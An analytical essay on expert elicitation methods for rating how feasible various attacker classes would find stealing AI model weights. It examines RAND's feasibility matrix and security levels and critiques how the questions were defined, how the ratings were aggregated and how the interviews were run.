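# Structured expert elicitation for judging cyber attack feasibility against AI developers

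## What is judged, and why experts are asked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing judgments, usually probabilities, from people who know a subject well. Analysts use it when a decision cannot wait for data, or when good data will probably never exist. Nuclear engineers have used it to estimate the likelihood of rare reactor failures, and volcanologists have used it for eruptions. In the 2020s analysts began using it to judge how easily various kinds of attacker could steal the most advanced AI models from the companies that build them.

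A widely used attempt at an answer comes from RAND, a US nonprofit that has long worked on national security. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways of getting closer to a company's models and rated, with the help of 32 experts, how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the method to algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how used to build a model.

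### Model weights as a target

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers. During training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the text well. The final numbers are the model weights, and they contain almost everything the developer has paid for. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer models have long since surpassed.

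Someone who copies the weights skips that bill. The thief needs computers to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, and needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of the calculations that use the weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. Weights also differ from algorithmic secrets in that a stolen weight file works right away, while a stolen training technique, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, is worth little without computing power, data and engineers.

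A company can change a stolen password, but it has no similar remedy for stolen model weights. The thief's copy does everything the original does and can be copied again at almost no cost. It also runs without any connection to the developer, so the safeguards on the developer's own service, such as watching for dangerous requests or closing a customer's account, don't affect it. Khawam (2026) similarly writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. With theft, the developer also may not notice that someone else has the weights, because it still has its own copy.

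The defender has one natural advantage: a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so moving them out of a building or across a network takes time and is easier to notice. This doesn't help protect a training technique that an engineer can remember.

### Five classes of attacker

Whether an attacker could steal a model's weights depends on who the attacker is, so Nevo and colleagues sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time and money.

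| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million |
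| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Resources define each class, and the labels are only illustrations. A famous criminal group therefore counts as OC1 or OC2 while it sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies. Each class also has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes divide a continuous scale unevenly, with the budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

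Attackers also differ in resources other than money. From OC4 upwards, they can draw on a state, which can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are run at the OC5 level.

OC3 is unusual because it covers both outside criminal gangs and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher who has no hacking team or million-dollar budget but already works with the company's sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because robust defences against each cost about the same, even though those defences only partly overlap.

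### Nine categories of attack

An attack vector, in this literature, is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. It need not be a whole theft, and real attackers usually string several together. RAND sorted its 38 vectors into nine categories:

- **Running unauthorized code** (4 vectors), for example through a known flaw in software that the company has not updated.
- **Compromising existing credentials** (4), for example by deceiving an employee into handing over a login.
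- **Undermining the access control system itself** (4), for example through a weakness that someone deliberately built into a security product.
- **Bypassing the primary security system altogether** (3), for example by finding a second, poorly guarded copy of the data.
- **AI-specific attack vectors** (5), for example distillation, which means training an imitation on the answers of the original model.
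- **Nontrivial access to data or networks** (3), for example by wiretap.
- **Unauthorized physical access to systems** (7), up to and including an armed break-in.
- **Supply chain attacks** (3), for example through a supplier who holds some of the company's information.
- **Human intelligence** (5), for example bribery.

Although the attacker never accesses the weights in distillation, RAND included it because its study covered the copying or mimicry of weights as well as their theft. Distillation has since become a political issue. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of using it against leading American models.

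The list includes much more than what most people would call hacking. Fifteen of the 38 vectors fall under physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and few people have first-hand knowledge of all these fields. RAND found that even some senior security experts had not heard of certain tools that states use, or presumed them infeasible. The 2026 study kept the nine categories and raised the count to 44 vectors, partly because people can reveal ideas in conversation.

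### The feasibility matrix and the security levels

Put the vectors down the side of a page and the attacker classes across the top, and the result is a feasibility matrix. Each cell holds one rating. In RAND's version the ratings run from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent and 5 a chance above 80 percent. Two of the 38 rows look like this:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
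|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

According to these ratings, even an amateur has about a 50% chance of deceiving somebody at an average technology company. The ratings also indicate that criminals could not plant an agent on the staff, but that a top state that makes it a priority would be almost certain to succeed.

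The ratings matter because RAND built its recommendations on them. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is a grade of protection against the attacker class of the same number. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading states. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could yet protect a model connected to the internet against attackers of the fifth class.

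A defence against a given vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attacker class has a rating above 1 for that vector in the matrix. Social engineering is rated 3 at OC1, so defences against it start at SL1. Candidate placement is first rated above 1 at OC4, so a measure that serves only to catch planted employees starts at SL4. Had the experts rated candidate placement 2 instead of 1 at OC3, a company aiming at SL3 would have needed that measure too. RAND also adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation and added overlapping defences in case some fail, so the final levels do not follow the rule exactly. Still, small differences of opinion at the bottom of the scale can change which defences a company should build.

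People now use the levels to assess particular companies. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, the level at which a company can probably stop a crime syndicate. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised the same story as placing them below level 3, which would mean they probably can't.

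### Why nobody can simply count

An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by looking up how many houses there are and how many burned. The matching figures for weight theft would be the number of attempts and the number of successes for each of the 190 combinations of attack vector and attacker class.

Publicly known cases could not fill even a few cells of the matrix. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. The press reports they cite concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. More recent cases are hard to classify. In early October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed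 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, and that evidence pointed to a cybercriminal group. An analyst entering this in the matrix would have to guess whether the group was OC2 or OC3, and would not know how many similar groups had tried and failed. Because Fireworks is a hosting company, the case is also weak evidence about the defences of a leading developer.

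The record of past attacks is biased as well as thin, because secrecy hides the most capable attackers most thoroughly. Most intrusions by state-grade groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected cases would therefore be too low, especially in the OC4 and OC5 columns, where the potential damage is greatest.

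Attack feasibility also changes as attackers and defenders adapt, so a rating describes it at only one moment. A statistician would have learned rather little about 2026 from the cases of 2022 and 2023. RAND marked seven of its vectors, including social engineering and all five in the AI-specific category, as liable to change very rapidly. One of the seven is distillation, which RAND rated 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5 in 2024. By September 2026, three US agencies were describing it as something that companies do systematically. This doesn't show the ratings were wrong, because they concern a single attempt, and many attempts at middling odds will produce many successes.

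Analysts have tried to work around the missing data. RAND recommends red-teaming, in which a company hires a team to attack it. The result shows what that team could do in that month. No company can hire a thousand specialists for several years and give them a state's wiretaps, so red-teaming cannot test the right-hand side of the matrix. Another common method is to estimate the price of an attack, for example from the market price of a previously unknown flaw in a web browser. This works tolerably well for a criminal who has to buy the flaw. It is misleading for a state that found the flaw years ago and has already used it elsewhere, because reusing it costs far less than starting from scratch.

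### Asking people instead

The remaining source of evidence is people who have carried out such attacks, defended against them, or read the classified reports. RAND relied on them even for its list of attack vectors, which includes a few that have no public evidence but for which several experts testified that real cases existed. This knowledge is the reason to ask experts, but outsiders cannot check their testimony, which is the method's weak point.

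Elicitation is an attempt to question experts carefully. It usually starts from an *interview protocol*, a written set of questions and explanations that the interviewer follows with each expert, so that any differences in their answers come from their opinions rather than from the questions.

The *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, adds rounds in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to keep experts from deferring to the most senior person. RAND's 2024 study used rounds, but its experts also met face to face.

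*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn towards a number or example they saw first. An expert who has just read that the group's tentative rating is 4 will probably answer closer to 4 than they would have unprompted. Any method that shows experts a draft or summary, including Delphi, risks anchoring them, but it also lets them correct each other's mistakes.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but someone who estimates the odds that a foreign intelligence service could plant an employee in an AI company may never learn the answer. Researchers therefore have to test calibration on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

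*Aggregation* means combining several experts' answers into one figure, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the answers. Suppose three experts put an attack's chance of success at 10, 15 and 80 percent. The mean is 35 percent, which is a 2 on RAND's scale. The median, the middle answer, is 15 percent, which is a 1. Under the rule that ties defences to ratings above 1, the attack would count as feasible for that class of attacker only if the mean were used.

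## What "feasible" means in the question put to experts

Experts can disagree usefully about a rating only if they have all answered the same question. One person will take "feasible" to mean that an attack could be done at all, and another that it would probably work. Nevo and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion with a boxed set of definitions, which they gave to the experts during discussions and feedback rounds and printed next to the finished ratings. Under those definitions, a rating stands for the probability that an attack succeeds, given several conditions.

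### One operation against an average company

The probability is the chance that a single operation succeeds with the attack in a real-world setting. An operation is the whole effort, using the people, time and money available to its class. If an amateur has a 50% chance of deceiving an employee, for example, that figure covers several days of trying, and the chance that any one email works may be far lower.

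The ratings divide the scale into five equal bands:

| Rating | Chance that the operation succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | Above 80% |

The bottom band loses the most detail. An amateur trying to find a previously unknown software flaw gets a 1, and so does an amateur trying to seize the company's premises by military force. Sixty-one of the 190 cells hold a 1, and readers can't tell from the table alone which of those attacks are very unlikely and which are absurd.

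The target is an average technology company with only the security that everybody has, which RAND equates with SL1. It uses multifactor login, off-the-shelf security software and basic training for new staff, but has no programme for catching insiders, a measure that first appears at SL3. Many of the ratings are therefore probably too high for an AI developer with stronger security, and the matrix can't be used to work out by how much.

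RAND asked the experts to assume an average company, with one exception. If an attack is aimed at a particular defence, they had to assume that the company has that defence. An average company has no air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside world), so without this assumption it would make no sense to ask how easily an attacker could get into one. However, the assumption makes the rows hard to compare. OC4 has a 2 for getting into an air-gapped network and a 5 for finding a less secure copy of the data, but the 2 is for an unusually careful company and the 5 is for an average one. RAND also didn't specify how strong the assumed defence is, so one expert may have pictured a server with its cable unplugged and another a military bunker.

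An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs several other vectors to get them out. RAND's example is a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random company device. That attack succeeds if access to the device brings the attacker closer to the weights, and fails if the device has no useful permissions.

RAND defines SL1 as security that can likely thwart amateurs, yet it gave amateurs a 3 for three different vectors against a company with SL1 security. These are consistent because an amateur who deceives an employee has completed only one step and will usually get stuck before reaching the weights. Even so, Nevo and colleagues warn that SL1 isn't reliable against "all but the most trivial attackers".

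### The best attacker in a class or an arbitrary one

RAND wrote in the box that each score represents the actor "most capable of performing the attack" within its class, which makes the score the chance of success for the best member. In the note under the table of ratings, it wrote that the score is the likelihood that "a single arbitrary actor" from the class will succeed, which is closer to an average over all members.

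The two can differ because each class covers a wide range of attackers and operations, up to a ceiling. An OC3 operation can cost anywhere from just over $10,000 to $1 million, and the class includes both criminal groups and insiders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten OC3 operations come from outside groups, each with a 10 percent chance of getting into a server room, and the tenth comes from an insider with a 70 percent chance. Experts would score the attack 4 if they judged the most capable actor, but 1 if they judged an arbitrary actor, whose chance is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16 percent. A company aiming for SL3 would have to guard the room under the first reading but could ignore the problem under the second.

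The experts received the box, so they presumably had the most capable actor in mind. That fits how RAND used the ratings, since its SL3 recommendations combine the measures needed against every kind of attacker in OC3. This reading seems right to me for a company choosing its defences, which has to stop the insider as well as the gang, but it is wrong for predicting how often thefts will happen. It also means that no real attacker matches the OC3 column, which combines the gang's money and tools with the insider's access.

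Another of RAND's rules fits the most capable actor in a class better than an arbitrary one. RAND disregarded an expert's claim that a class could not carry out an attack if there were several known cases of such attackers doing so. Those cases show that some members of the class can do it, but not that the chance of success is above 20 percent, because an attack that works one time in fifty will also produce several cases if enough people try it.

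AI companies have used similarly loose wording in their own commitments. Under one security standard, Anthropic promised to check that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers and the company's own employees, much as in OC3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the standard for setting no numerical threshold. "Most attackers" is also a weak phrase, since most attackers are probably amateurs.

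### Why 20 percent matters more than the other boundaries

RAND's rule for placing defences depends on whether a rating is above 1, so "feasible" in practice means a chance of success above 20 percent. Nevo and colleagues call a vector rated 1 "likely infeasible" and a vector with any higher rating "likely feasible", so an attack with a 30 percent chance of success counts as feasible. A threshold this low is reasonable for a defender, who can't get stolen weights back, but 20 percent is also where the first of the scale's five equal bands ends.

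The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The next table uses RAND's published ratings to show how many of the 38 vectors would first need a defence at each level under the current 20 percent threshold and under a 40 percent threshold.

| Level at which a defence is first needed | Line at 20% | Line at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 3 |
| SL2 | 5 | 2 |
| SL3 | 14 | 14 |
| SL4 | 8 | 10 |
| SL5 | 1 | 7 |
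| No level | 0 | 2 |

The totals for SL3 happen to match, but most of the vectors counted are different. If the threshold were 40 percent, 26 vectors would move to a higher level, two would drop out, and only ten would stay at the same level. RAND's actual lists of defences would change less, because RAND also adjusted the levels for other reasons.

For its 2026 study of algorithmic secrets, RAND asked experts only whether each attack was feasible, then combined their yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A score there presumably reflects how many experts answered yes, so a 4 doesn't mean the same as a 4 in the 2024 study. Suppose every expert on a panel gives an attack a 30 percent chance of success. Under the 2024 definitions, they would all give it a 2. If they could only answer yes or no, they might all say yes, and the attack would get the top score, or all say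 no, and it would get the bottom one.

### Ten attempts at 15 percent

Each rating is for one operation. Nevo and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack with a 15 percent chance of success rates a 1 on RAND's scale, or "likely infeasible". If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, all ten fail with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so at least one succeeds about 80 percent of the time. To keep the total risk from ten attempts below 20 percent, the chance per attempt would have to be about 2 percent or less, and a company can't determine from a rating of 1 whether the chance is that low.

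The weak point in this calculation is the word "independent". Ten burglars who all try the same door will all fail if the lock is good. Whether repeated attempts add up depends on where the 15 percent comes from, as three versions of the same figure show:

| Where the 15% comes from | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts on one company |
|---|---|
| Each attempt is a fresh gamble at 15% | 80% |
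| There is a 30% chance that the company has the flaw, and if it does, each attempt works half the time | 30% |
| There is a 30% chance that an attacker is willing to try, and each actual attempt works half the time | Over 99% |

In the third row, if the 15 percent includes the chance that someone is willing to attack, it doesn't apply to actual attempts, because anyone who has made an attempt was willing. Each of ten actual attempts then has a 50 percent chance of success, and the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand.

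### Able and willing

In RAND's ratings, the experts gave one score covering all three of these factors. According to the box, the score estimates the chance that the target has the weakness and that the attacker is able to exploit it and willing to go ahead given the costs and risks.

RAND defines willingness fairly narrowly. The experts were to imagine an attacker who needs this attack to get the weights, so the remaining question is whether the attacker would go that far. Armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, while military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. The most capable states have armies, so the low scores for a takeover probably reflect fear of the consequences more than a lack of soldiers. Nevo and colleagues also mostly assumed a foreign state that wants to take the weights in secret. They warn that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose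 intelligence services have a history of using force at home.

An attack that an attacker could carry out 90 percent of the time but would attempt only 10 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance overall. So does an attack that the attacker would attempt 90 percent of the time but could carry out only 10 percent of the time. Both get a 1. The first could become likely within a week if a political crisis made a government willing to take the risk, and the threat of retaliation might deter it. The second will become likely only if the attacker acquires new skills or tools, and better security would help prevent it.

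The two also call for different experts. A former hacker may know how hard it is to get into a building's systems but not what a foreign government would risk to do so, while a former intelligence analyst may be in the opposite position. Asking each for a single number makes them guess at the half they don't know, so two experts can give different numbers even when they agree on everything they know.

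RAND's approach helps a company avoid spending its limited budget on defenses against attacks that nobody would dare to carry out. If the experts had rated ability alone, a top state might have scored a 5 almost everywhere, and the OC5 column would have been no help in setting priorities. But an analyst can get the same benefit by asking for separate numbers for ability and willingness and multiplying them.

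Other risk assessors already keep two such numbers apart. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains the 800-30 risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, using an attack meant to knock a website offline. The assessor estimates how likely such attacks are, then how likely an attack is to cause downtime, and combines the two into an overall likelihood. NIST's first number is broader than RAND's estimate of willingness because it also covers whether anybody will choose this target.

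### A better-specified question

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, is more precise in some ways. It adapts RAND's levels for weight theft. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching attacker class to steal a leading model's weights in under two months. The question covers the whole theft and specifies a deadline and a probability.

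The definition still has gaps. It is unclear whether the two months cover all the preparation or only the final stage, because RAND defines an OC4 operation as taking a year and an OC5 operation as taking years. The definition also leaves out whether the company notices the attack. And even a 5 percent chance of success per attempt gives about a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

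The opposite approach is to leave only the probability vague. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the assets a company has to protect, including its research, its model weights, and its models' inputs and outputs, and describes the attacker in RAND's terms. But it defines the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker. Two experts could agree on every fact about a building and still disagree about whether it meets that definition.

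The question should also describe the attacker carefully. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that people who assess the misuse of AI models often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes before an evaluation begins: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. RAND combined people, time and money into one scale, whereas separate attributes would distinguish the gang from the insider. For weight theft I would add a seventh attribute, existing access to the company, because that access makes an insider dangerous.

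Putting these pieces together, a question for one part of OC3 might read:

> Ten experienced criminals with $1 million and no inside help set out to steal the weights of the most capable model at a developer whose security meets SL2. What is the chance that they get a complete copy within twelve months? What is the chance that they get it before the developer notices them? If they fail, what is the chance that a second, equally capable group would succeed?

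The last part measures how much experts think repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An expert who says 15 percent for the first group and 15 percent again for the second is treating the attempts as independent. An expert who thinks the company probably doesn't have the flaw should give a lower figure after one failure, about 9 percent in the version where the flaw exists 30 percent of the time and works half the time. The experts would then answer the same question about an insider. They should be asked separately about willingness, for example how many of ten such groups would try to bribe an employee if nothing else had worked.

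All this would take the experts time, since four answers for each of the 190 cells comes to 760 answers. But RAND's levels depend only on where each row first rises above 20 percent. Finding that point takes one cell for each of the ten vectors that amateurs can already manage and two cells for each of the other 28. An analyst could ask the long version of the question for those 66 cells and the short version for the rest, but might miss a row where the original rating was badly wrong.

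## The RAND interviews behind the 2024 feasibility ratings

The 190 ratings in RAND (2024) came from more than a year of interviews, written comments and workshops with 32 experts, most of whom work in security for governments, security firms or AI companies. The team first sorted attackers into classes and listed the attack vectors, then rated each vector for each class and built the security levels from the ratings.

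Experts helped at every step, so the people who judged how feasible an attack is also commented on the definition of the attacker and on the defences that RAND recommends. A good fit between the ratings and the recommendations therefore isn't independent evidence for either.

### First interviews without any probabilities

RAND printed the questions from its first interviews in an appendix and calls them an informal protocol. The interviewer described the report's goals, then asked what attacks AI developers should worry about and what defences deserve priority. Other questions covered attacks unique to model weights, attacks that companies underrate, and public examples of the more controversial attacks. Near the end, the interviewer asked who else RAND should talk to and whether the expert would review drafts.

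At this stage RAND didn't ask experts for any probabilities. The interviewers varied the wording, followed up freely on answers, and skipped questions that didn't suit the expert. This would be a poor way to measure opinion, since two experts' answers might differ only because they were asked different questions.

Interviewing experts without a fixed questionnaire was still a reasonable way to find out which attacks exist. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the study's lead author said that the team "didn't have remotely all of the information" it needed. A fixed questionnaire would have covered only the attacks that the team already knew about.

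Later in the process, RAND also asked experts for their thoughts on prominent or controversial suggestions from earlier interviews. Unlike the first expert, who had to come up with attacks unaided, these experts could react to what others had said. This probably did little harm to the list of attack vectors, since RAND looked for real-world cases of each one and included only a few on testimony alone. It may have done more harm to the feasibility ratings, if experts had to rate attacks they had first heard of from the interviewer.

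VentureBeat reported that the 2023 interim version of RAND's study listed 40 attack vectors, two more than the final version. Some experts may therefore have commented on a slightly different list from the one in the published table.

### Who filled in which cells

RAND got the ratings by going back to the same experts. It first asked them for scores on its five-point scale, then showed them the tentative scores and asked for corrections. Finally, it held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with each other and suggest further changes.

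According to the appendix, experts received the table "to fill in or suggest changes". An expert who would have written a 3 in an empty row may well leave an existing 2 alone because the disagreement doesn't seem worth mentioning. RAND doesn't say how many experts filled in empty rows and how many reviewed existing ratings, so nobody outside the project can tell how many of the 190 ratings began as unprompted judgments.

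Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. If all 32 had commented on ten vectors each, each vector would have received between eight and nine comments on average. At five vectors each, the average would have been about four. The comments were surely uneven, since many more security people know about stolen passwords than about wiretaps. An expert who commented on a vector may not have scored all five classes of attacker, so some ratings for a given vector and attacker class might rest on the opinions of two or three people.

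RAND encouraged experts to comment first on estimates they thought were mistaken. This is a sensible use of their time, but it makes silence hard to interpret, because an expert might say nothing out of agreement, ignorance or haste. Suppose twenty experts look at a tentative rating of 3, and two of them say it should be 5. If the other 18 all agree with the 3, the average is 3.2 and the rating stays at 3. If 15 of the 18 don't know, the informed opinions are three 3s and two 5s, which average 3.8, so the rating should be 4. RAND doesn't say how it treated silence.

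### The "center of mass"

RAND describes each published score as a rough, rounded average of the opinions it received. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the team settled on figures that RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages.

A rating can depend on how the analyst interprets an expert's answer. In an invented example, one expert scores an attack 2, another says "3 or 4", and a third says that a serious gang could do it but that no gang would bother. An analyst who focuses on "no gang would bother" might count the third answer as a 1, for an average of about 2.2, which rounds to 2. One who focuses on "could do it" might count it as a 4, for an average of about 3.2, which rounds to 3. Having two analysts score the same notes separately would have measured how often this happens, but RAND reports no such check.

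RAND also didn't publish the number of experts behind each score or the range of their answers. A 3 could come from five experts who all said 3, meaning they think the attack is about as likely to work as not. It could also come from two who said 1, two who said 5 and one who said 3, meaning they disagree about whether the attack is possible at all. In that case, a company should try to find out what some of the experts know that the others don't. Publishing the number of experts who answered and the lowest and highest scores for each cell would have been enough to tell the two cases apart.

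### Claims that RAND set aside

In practice, RAND's rule of disregarding scores that known cases contradict can hardly ever lower a rating. The rule still seems reasonable, since facts should override opinions.

A few known successes were enough for RAND to reject "infeasible", but rejecting "feasible" would require a record of failures. Suppose an expert rates an attack 4, meaning at least a 60 percent chance of success. If five independent attempts had all failed, that rating would look very doubtful, since at 60 percent, five failures would happen only about one time in a hundred. But hardly anybody has such a record, because attackers don't publish their failures, and a company that stops an intrusion early may never learn who was behind it or what they wanted.

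Because RAND's classes are cumulative, a few cases involving criminal gangs contradict a claim of infeasibility for OC3, OC4 and OC5 all at once.

Another invented example shows how the rule can change a rating. Five experts score an attack 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1, and under RAND's placement rule a company would need no defence against that class. If a researcher then finds several cases, the three 1s are discarded, the rating becomes 2, and the company needs a defence. But the three experts may have known about the cases and still believed that the attack works one time in ten, which is a 1 on RAND's scale. Showing them the cases and asking again would have been better.

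RAND doesn't say how many claims it set aside, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably largest in the middle columns. At the bottom, many failed attacks are on record, which lowers the scores. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the lead author said that amateur and opportunistic attacks supply tens of thousands of examples a year, and that capable companies can usually stop them. At the very top, few cases are public, so there is less evidence to contradict anyone's claims.

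RAND thinks the assessment is more likely to understate the threat, partly because states probably have kinds of attack that no outside expert knows about. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk given with co-author Dan Lahav, Nevo (2025) used the example of reading information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The researcher Van Eck published the method in 1985, but many states had used it since the Second World War. An expert panel in 1980 might have left it out. Omissions like this leave rows out of the table, while the rule about contradicted claims raises the scores in the rows that are there. Both errors can occur in the same table without cancelling out, because a company could spend too much on a listed attack and nothing on an unlisted one.

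### What the ratings look like

The next table gives the average of RAND's published ratings in each category. Each rating stands for a band of probabilities, so the averages are only a rough guide. The last column gives RAND's description of how much the experts' opinions varied.

| Category (number of vectors) | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Variation in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Relatively little |
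| Compromising existing credentials (4) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | Relatively little |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Relatively little |
| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 | Relatively little |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | Agreed that it was uncertain |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | Very varied |
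| Unauthorized physical access (7) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | Very varied |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | Very varied |
| Human intelligence (5) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | Very varied |

The average feasibility ratings across all 38 vectors are 1.3, 1.6, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.2 for OC1 through OC5, so the largest increase is from OC2 to OC3. Between those two levels, the ratings for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4, and the rating for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 to 3. OC3 is the first level that includes gangs and insiders, and insiders may already have a pass to the building.

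Twenty of the 38 vectors are rated 5 for a top state's highest-priority operation against the average company that RAND asked about. Only two are rated as low as 2: military takeover and a deliberately planted weakness in a product that controls access.

Some ratings barely rise with the attacker's resources. Exploiting a mistake in the company's security settings scores 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so a top state gets the same score as a gang. This makes sense if the main uncertainty is whether the company has made a useful mistake, which doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. Planting a portable device scores 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, which suggests that a gang can do nearly everything the attack requires.

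Scores in other rows rise steeply at the end. Armed break-in scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4; digital access to an air-gapped network scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4; and evading physical access controls scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. These scores mostly reflect judgments about what a state can do and would dare to do.

The ratings for human intelligence, nontrivial access and physical access rise most between criminals (OC3) and top states (OC5), and all three are among the categories on which the experts' opinions varied most. The supply chain category doesn't fit this pattern, since criminals already score 4 on two of its three vectors.

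### Where the experts agreed and where they didn't

RAND describes the agreement among interviewees only in words, so "relatively little" variation could mean that everyone chose the same rating or that most ratings were within a point of each other. RAND says opinions varied more on attacks that fall outside digital security, that academics seldom study, or that few attackers use.

Expert opinions varied especially widely on two vectors. One was side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the physical by-products of computing, such as power use, noise or radiation. The other was having a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Opinions varied little overall in the category that includes zero-days. Experts agree fairly well on whether an attacker can find one such flaw, but the number a government keeps in reserve is secret, and people don't learn it from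 a career in ordinary computer security.

Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific attacks. The table doesn't convey this well, even though an asterisk marks these vectors as liable to change quickly. Gangs get a 4 for exploiting flaws in ordinary software that the company hasn't updated, an attack with a long record. They also get a 4 for finding weaknesses in machine learning software, which experts were much less sure about.

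Across all vectors, opinions converged much more for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Some of the agreement about amateurs (OC1) may come from the width of the lowest band, since 28 of their 38 ratings are 1s. The band's width can't explain the agreement about OC3, where the ratings are spread across nine 1s, ten 2s, six 3s, eleven 4s and two 5s.

A better explanation for OC3 is that the experts have seen similar evidence. The lead author told Rodriguez and Harris that attacks by amateurs and lone professionals are very well documented. He said OC3 has fewer documented cases, but enough for a decent understanding, and that there is "huge uncertainty" above it. If this is right, the first three columns deserve considerably more trust than the last two.

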